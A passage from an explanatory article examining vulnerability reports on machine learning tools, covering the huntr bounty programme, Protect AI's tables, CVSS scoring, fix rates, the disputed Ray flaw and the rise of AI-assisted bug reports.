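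In a full takeover, all three harms are High. The standard combines them as 1 − (1 − 0.56)³ = 0.9148. If the harm stays within the component, the impact is 6.42 × 0.9148 = 5.873, and the score is 9.8. If the harm reaches further, a different formula applies:

7.52 × (0.9148 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.9148 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 6.048

The standard adds the exploitability to this and multiplies the sum by 1.08. The result is 10.73, but scores stop at 10.

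A flaw that only exposes files can score at most 8.6, even if its scope is wider, so whoever gave MLflow's CVE-2023-6977 a 10 must have counted some further harm. Similar flaws could also get different scores within one report. In June 2024, Protect AI listed an "arbitrary file reading" flaw in LoLLMs, a web interface for various AI systems, at 9.8 and a Windows-only file-reading flaw in the same software at 7.5.

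huntr and the NVD's analysts often differed in such judgements. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for huntr.dev as of 01/21/2024* (2024) reports agreement on 226 of 320 ratings, or 70.6%. For one flaw from 2022, the only difference was that huntr rated the harm to integrity as Low and the NVD rated it as High. By the formula above, this changes the score from 9.4 to 9.8.

### What the tables contain

Protect AI did not total its entries by product. Counting the rows of three tables gives these figures:

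| Report | Flaws | Marked unfixed | Critical | Products with the most entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 15 | 6 | 8 | – |
| May 2024 | 32 | 0 | 7 | LoLLMs 8, AnythingLLM 7 |
| June 2024 | 31 | 0 | 12 | Lunary 9, AnythingLLM 6, LoLLMs 4 |

Four of the six flaws still unfixed in November were critical, and Protect AI told users to restrict access to the software. The improvement by May may partly reflect a change in how Protect AI chose what to publish. In the 2024 reports, the company added that it worked with maintainers to ensure a fix before publication. If it held back flaws until a patch was ready, the tables would show every flaw as fixed, however long the maintainers took.

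The entries were also heavily concentrated in a few tools. SecurityWeek named 11 of the 15 flaws in the November report, all of them in H2O-3, MLflow or Ray. In May, LoLLMs and AnythingLLM accounted for 15 of the 32 flaws and six of the seven critical ones, according to Protect AI's table. In June, these two applications and Lunary accounted for 19 of 31. The critical flaws in April were more widely spread, since BeyondMachines names ten tools that had them.

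The same weakness can also appear in several entries. Three of Lunary's nine entries in June concern people deleting datasets without permission. Their scores were 9.1, 8.2 and 7.5, and version 1.2.8 fixed all three. A researcher who finds one missing check in a program has good reason to look for another there, especially if each report earns a bounty.

What the tables listed also depended on the rules for what counted as a vulnerability. The May table included two ways to use Lunary's paid features for free, one of them with a high severity score of 7.5. Under its September 2025 guidelines, huntr would probably mark such payment bypasses as informational if they did not affect security. The July and August tables also included flaws in general-purpose Python packages such as idna, zipp and Setuptools.

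Protect AI nevertheless said in the introductions to its 2024 reports that the tools in general "likely come out of the box with vulnerabilities" that could lead to a complete takeover. This was true of H2O-3 and Ray as their users installed them in 2023. The tables can't show how common such vulnerabilities were in other tools. huntr had more than 125 repositories in scope at its relaunch, but the flaws in the May table came from nine projects and those in the June table from 11. Protect AI did not say how many of the others its researchers had examined without finding anything.

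## Fixes, disputes and the question of security maturity, 2024 to 2026

Security researchers who attack machine learning tools tend to think poorly of the tools' security. A full-time AI security researcher described AI engineers and their tools as "high privilege, low security" in the abstract of *I Hunt AI Engineers*, a 2024 talk at NolaCon. JFrog, which sells software for managing and securing code, wrote that the immaturity of machine learning leads to more vulnerabilities than in established kinds of software. Protect AI was more cautious in *Securing U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, its March 2025 advice to the White House, where it wrote that AI systems are vulnerable "like any other software".

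The high privilege is easy to show, since a tracking server often holds cloud credentials as well as models. Showing that the tools are less secure than other widely used software is harder because it requires a comparison, and huntr stopped collecting reports on most other software in 2023.

### Nygate's own statements

Nygate is now a principal product manager for threat research at Palo Alto Networks. The company's profile of him, *Get to know Adam Nygate*, describes huntr as one of the ten largest contributors to the NVD since 2022, but doesn't cover how secure the software was.

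Nygate has published little on the question of security maturity. In August 2023, the week huntr relaunched, he was a guest on The MLSecOps Podcast's *Exploring AI/ML Security Risks* (2023), where Protect AI's staff asked security experts about the overall state of AI security and the largest threat to it. The show notes list these questions without his answers.

Nygate's main signed statement since 2024 is *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (Klein and Nygate, 2026), a post he wrote with Julie Klein, a colleague at Palo Alto Networks. They argue that the CVE system assumes software flaws that a patch or a settings change can fix. An attacker can also corrupt a model by poisoning its training data, or extract sensitive information about that data from the model's answers. The CVE Program covers vulnerabilities but not harmful objects such as poisoned datasets and backdoored models. Klein and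 Nygate want to bring such risks into the existing system, which they call mature, and support the US government's plan for a centre where companies would share information about AI threats.

The post implies that even carefully compiled CVE counts miss part of the risk of using AI, though it does not compare machine learning tools with other software. huntr's open-source programme also missed this part of the risk because it dealt almost entirely with ordinary software flaws.

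### 6,427 reports compared

The most direct comparison comes from *Poster*, a short paper for a 2025 security conference by Ayala and Garcia, two of the researchers who had surveyed maintainers about huntr. They collected 6,427 reports from huntr's website. For AI and machine learning projects, they took up to 100 of the most recent reports per project, from September 2023 to February 2025. The reports on other software dated from September 2021 to September 2023. Ayala and Garcia did not state how many reports each group contained.

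Path traversal was the most common type of flaw in the AI projects, at 11.3%. It was followed by faulty access control (7.6%), denial of service, which makes a system unavailable (5.9%), command injection (5.5%) and stored cross-site scripting (4.2%), in which an attacker plants a script in a page that other users open. All five are common in ordinary web software. Ayala and Garcia noted that the flaws did not match expert lists of machine learning risks. This is partly because the flaws came from a bounty programme for flaws in code, which is unlikely to uncover problems such as poisoned data.

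The severity ratings look alarming beside those for all the vulnerabilities in the NVD in 2022:

| Severity | AI projects on huntr | NVD, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.1% | 14.7% |
| Medium | 25.7% | 60.7% |
| High or critical | 72.2% | 24.6% |

But a bounty programme pays more for severe flaws, so researchers have less reason to spend time on minor ones and a reason to exaggerate severity. Eleven of the 17 maintainers whom Ayala and colleagues interviewed had received reports that overstated the severity, and one said people "would just check off all the maximums". A fairer baseline would be the ratings of huntr's own reports on other software, which the poster does not include.

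### Half fixed against nearly all

The largest difference was in repairs. Maintainers had fixed 50.5% of the flaws in AI projects and 99.7% of those in other software. Ayala and Garcia took this as a sign that AI vulnerabilities are more complex and harder to patch. The types of flaw make that doubtful. MLflow's maintainers, for example, repeatedly failed to keep file paths inside a folder, a problem unrelated to machine learning that programmers have known how to solve for decades.

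huntr's publication rules may explain much of the gap. Maintainers who used the platform before the relaunch listed among its helpful features that it kept reports private and published them after patching. If that was the normal practice, nearly every public report from those years would concern a repaired flaw, because the unrepaired ones would have stayed out of sight. Under the later 90-day rule, unrepaired flaws became public too, including those in neglected projects whose maintainers never answered. The same maintainers working at the same speed could then appear to have become much worse at fixing flaws.

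The 90-day deadline may also have affected review times. Reviews for AI projects averaged 85.7 days, with 81.5% taking between one and three months and only 3.3% taking less than a month. Without a deadline, review times would probably vary more, with some maintainers answering within days and others taking most of a year. The clustering below 90 days suggests that many reviews ended as huntr's deadline approached. Ayala and Garcia found that AI reports took longer to review than other reports, and their statistical tests make chance an unlikely explanation. However, the tests cannot separate the effect of the type of software from the effect of the change of rules.

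A fix rate of 50.5% is bad for users, whatever the rate was elsewhere. Protect AI's monthly reports for May and June 2024 listed only fixed flaws, so their readers would not have guessed that so many others stayed open.

Another 44.4% of the AI flaws with CVE numbers were missing from the NVD. Ayala and Garcia attribute this partly to NIST, which fell behind in 2024 as the number of new vulnerabilities outgrew its capacity. The backlog affected all kinds of software, so it is little evidence of a problem specific to machine learning. Still, a company whose scanner relied on the NVD could run a vulnerable tool without receiving an alert, even if the tool's maintainers had done everything right.

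### What maintainers find hard

Ayala and colleagues' surveys help explain why flaws stay open, although their participants maintained open-source projects of all kinds. Of the 51 maintainers in the first survey, 38 had no security background and 29 had no sponsorship or public funding for their project. When asked to list the challenges of reviewing reports, 22 mentioned low-quality reports or spam, the most common answer.

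Seven of the 17 interviewees had received reports of "attacks" that required administrator rights. One compared these to people shooting themselves in the foot, since an administrator is unlikely to sabotage his own software. Another had four or five people report the same bug at about the same time.

Fixing a real flaw could also be hard. In the second survey, 90 maintainers ranked writing tests for their fixes third among 12 challenges. This is relevant to the MLflow bypasses, because a test that repeats only the attack in the report will pass even if a slightly different attack still works. One interviewee had so much trouble fixing a flaw that he removed the feature.

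Still, three interviewees said that outside attention had uncovered old flaws, some of which had been in the code for ten years. Five had adopted safer coding practices after reviewing reports. All 17 wanted to find time for reports of legitimate vulnerabilities.

These accounts weaken the case that the problem is specific to machine learning. The open-source projects in the surveys typically lacked money and security training. Machine learning tools would be less mature only if their maintainers had less of both than other maintainers, or had the same resources but worked on software where mistakes are more dangerous. The second is plausible for small AI applications that quickly became popular, but the surveys did not test it.

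### Is a missing login a flaw?

A fix rate also depends on whether the maintainers agree that there is something to fix. The best-known disagreement concerned Ray.

In August 2023 the security consultancy Bishop Fox told Anyscale, the company behind Ray, that anyone who could reach Ray's jobs interface over the network could submit a program and have the cluster run it. Ray is designed to run submitted programs, and it did not check who was submitting them. The flaw is listed as CVE-2023-48022, with a severity score of 9.8.

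Anyscale fixed other flaws that researchers reported around the same time, but disputed this one. It argued that Ray exists to execute code across a cluster and has no way to distinguish a user's program from an attacker's, so the security boundary had to lie in the network around the cluster. Ray's documentation already included instructions to run it in a strictly controlled environment. Anyscale conceded that reasonable people could disagree and promised to add authentication later as an extra layer of defence.

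In March 2024 Oligo, an Israeli security company, reported that attackers had been exploiting exposed Ray clusters since at least September 2023, in a campaign it called ShadowRay. Oligo found hundreds of compromised clusters. The attackers used the clusters' expensive processors to mine cryptocurrency, and they could read passwords and access tokens for other services. Some scanners did not show the CVE because it was disputed, so owners who checked for known vulnerabilities could miss it.

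Anyscale then released a tool that checks whether a cluster is reachable from the internet. In November 2025 Oligo described a second campaign, in which attackers used compromised clusters to find and infect others. Oligo also counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet. Around the same time, Ray gained an optional token-based login.

A login that was on by default would have stopped strangers from submitting jobs to Ray servers exposed to the open internet. Anyscale was right that a login would not make it wise to expose them, but its documentation had failed to keep people from doing so. MongoDB, a popular database, similarly left password protection off by default for years, and in early 2017 attackers wiped tens of thousands of exposed databases and demanded ransoms. Later that year, its developers made new installations accept connections only from the same machine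 by default. Judged by default settings rather than CVE counts, machine learning tooling looks several years behind older software.

Bounty programmes also differ on which behaviours are flaws and which are accepted risks. According to Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face Transformers megatron_gpt2 Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), a malicious model file could run code on the computer of anyone who opened it with the Transformers library. The Zero Day Initiative reported this to another company's bounty programme in September 2025, which rejected the report as out of scope eight days later. In December, the Zero Day Initiative published the flaw as a "0Day", its label for flaws without a patch. The same behaviour would therefore count as a serious vulnerability in only one of the two programmes' totals.

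### Evidence from companies that sell protection

Protect AI has a commercial interest in its general claims about the field, so they need support from other sources. JFrog provides some. In 2024 its researchers reported 22 vulnerabilities in 15 machine learning projects, which they had found with their own methods and without huntr. They found the same ordinary mistakes as Protect AI in many of the same kinds of tools, including path traversal in a tool from Weights & Biases, a rival of MLflow, and missing access checks in ZenML.

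JFrog also distinguished dangers inherent in how machine learning works, such as model formats that can execute code when loaded, from mistakes or omissions in a particular product, such as a missing login. This distinction matters for the question of maturity because maintainers can correct a product's mistakes as they gain experience, but a tool that must run other people's models will stay risky however experienced they are.

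JFrog's findings only partly corroborate Protect AI's, because JFrog also sells security products and its researchers also went looking for flaws in machine learning software. JFrog based its comparison with established software on critical CVEs, and MLflow had many more of these than Jenkins, an older server for automating software builds. Jenkins had been through more than a decade of scrutiny by then, so researchers may already have found its easiest flaws. Having undergone that scrutiny is one kind of maturity, but it reflects a product's age more than its developers' care.

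In April 2025, around the time of the event covered in *Palo Alto Networks at Hello Tomorrow* (2025), Palo Alto Networks announced that it intended to buy Protect AI. huntr came with the purchase that summer. Swanson also moved to Palo Alto Networks, which introduced him in *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026) with the words "AI security is no longer optional, it's urgent". huntr says its work will now help strengthen Prisma AIRS, the new owner's product for protecting AI systems. Its search for flaws therefore remains tied to the sale of protection, as it was under Protect AI.

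### AI-generated reports and the value of counting

By the time huntr stopped taking reports on open-source software in June 2026, language models had changed the work of both researchers and maintainers. The Apache Software Foundation wrote that most of the reports it received, from any source, were "LLM-assisted in some way", and that those from huntr appeared especially sloppy. It had looked at huntr's reports only as a courtesy, because the researchers did not follow Apache's procedure. Huntr also offered no good way to manage the reports automatically.

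Other programmes had similar trouble. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that the Internet Bug Bounty, a programme run through HackerOne that pays for reports of flaws in widely used open-source software, paused its rewards. HackerOne said AI had shifted the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them. Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, kept accepting reports but could no longer pay for them. A month earlier, Google had stopped accepting AI-generated submissions to its open-source programme.

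At first, maintainers struggled mostly with bad reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a data transfer tool with perhaps 30 billion installations, had complained for years about "AI slop" and closed the project's bounty programme. He writes on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that "high quality chaos" replaced the slop starting around March 2026. Good reports are more useful, but maintainers can't dismiss them as they can bad ones, because they have to fix the flaws described.

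After testing new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Palo Alto Networks disclosed 26 CVEs in its own products in one batch in May 2026, compared with its usual five or so, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The number rose because the company had searched harder, not because its code had suddenly become worse, and it knew of no attacks that used the new flaws. Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026) adds that about 30% of the models' findings were false positives, even though the company's experts had spent a great deal of time giving the models context and guidance. A bounty hunter who submits a model's findings without doing that work will probably have a higher error rate, and an unpaid maintainer then has to check them.

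The company later ran its own scanner, NOVA, over 3,915 open-source projects. According to Futurum Group's *Can Frontier Virtual Patching Close the AI Exposure Gap?*, NOVA produced 14,090 validated findings in two months, or 3.6 per project. Nearly 40% had high or critical ratings, and only 85 findings were already public. Palo Alto Networks sells temporary protection against unpatched flaws, so it benefits from a high count. But even if many of the findings were trivial, the known vulnerabilities in those projects would be a small part of the total, and a project might have few CVEs only because nobody had searched it.

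Raw counts of reports or CVEs are therefore a poor measure of maturity, and they get worse as searching gets easier. Automated scanning could provide a better measure if researchers ran the same tool and settings on machine learning projects and on other software of similar size, age and popularity. They could then check a random sample of the findings by hand and record how long maintainers took to fix the real ones and how many of the fixes remained effective.
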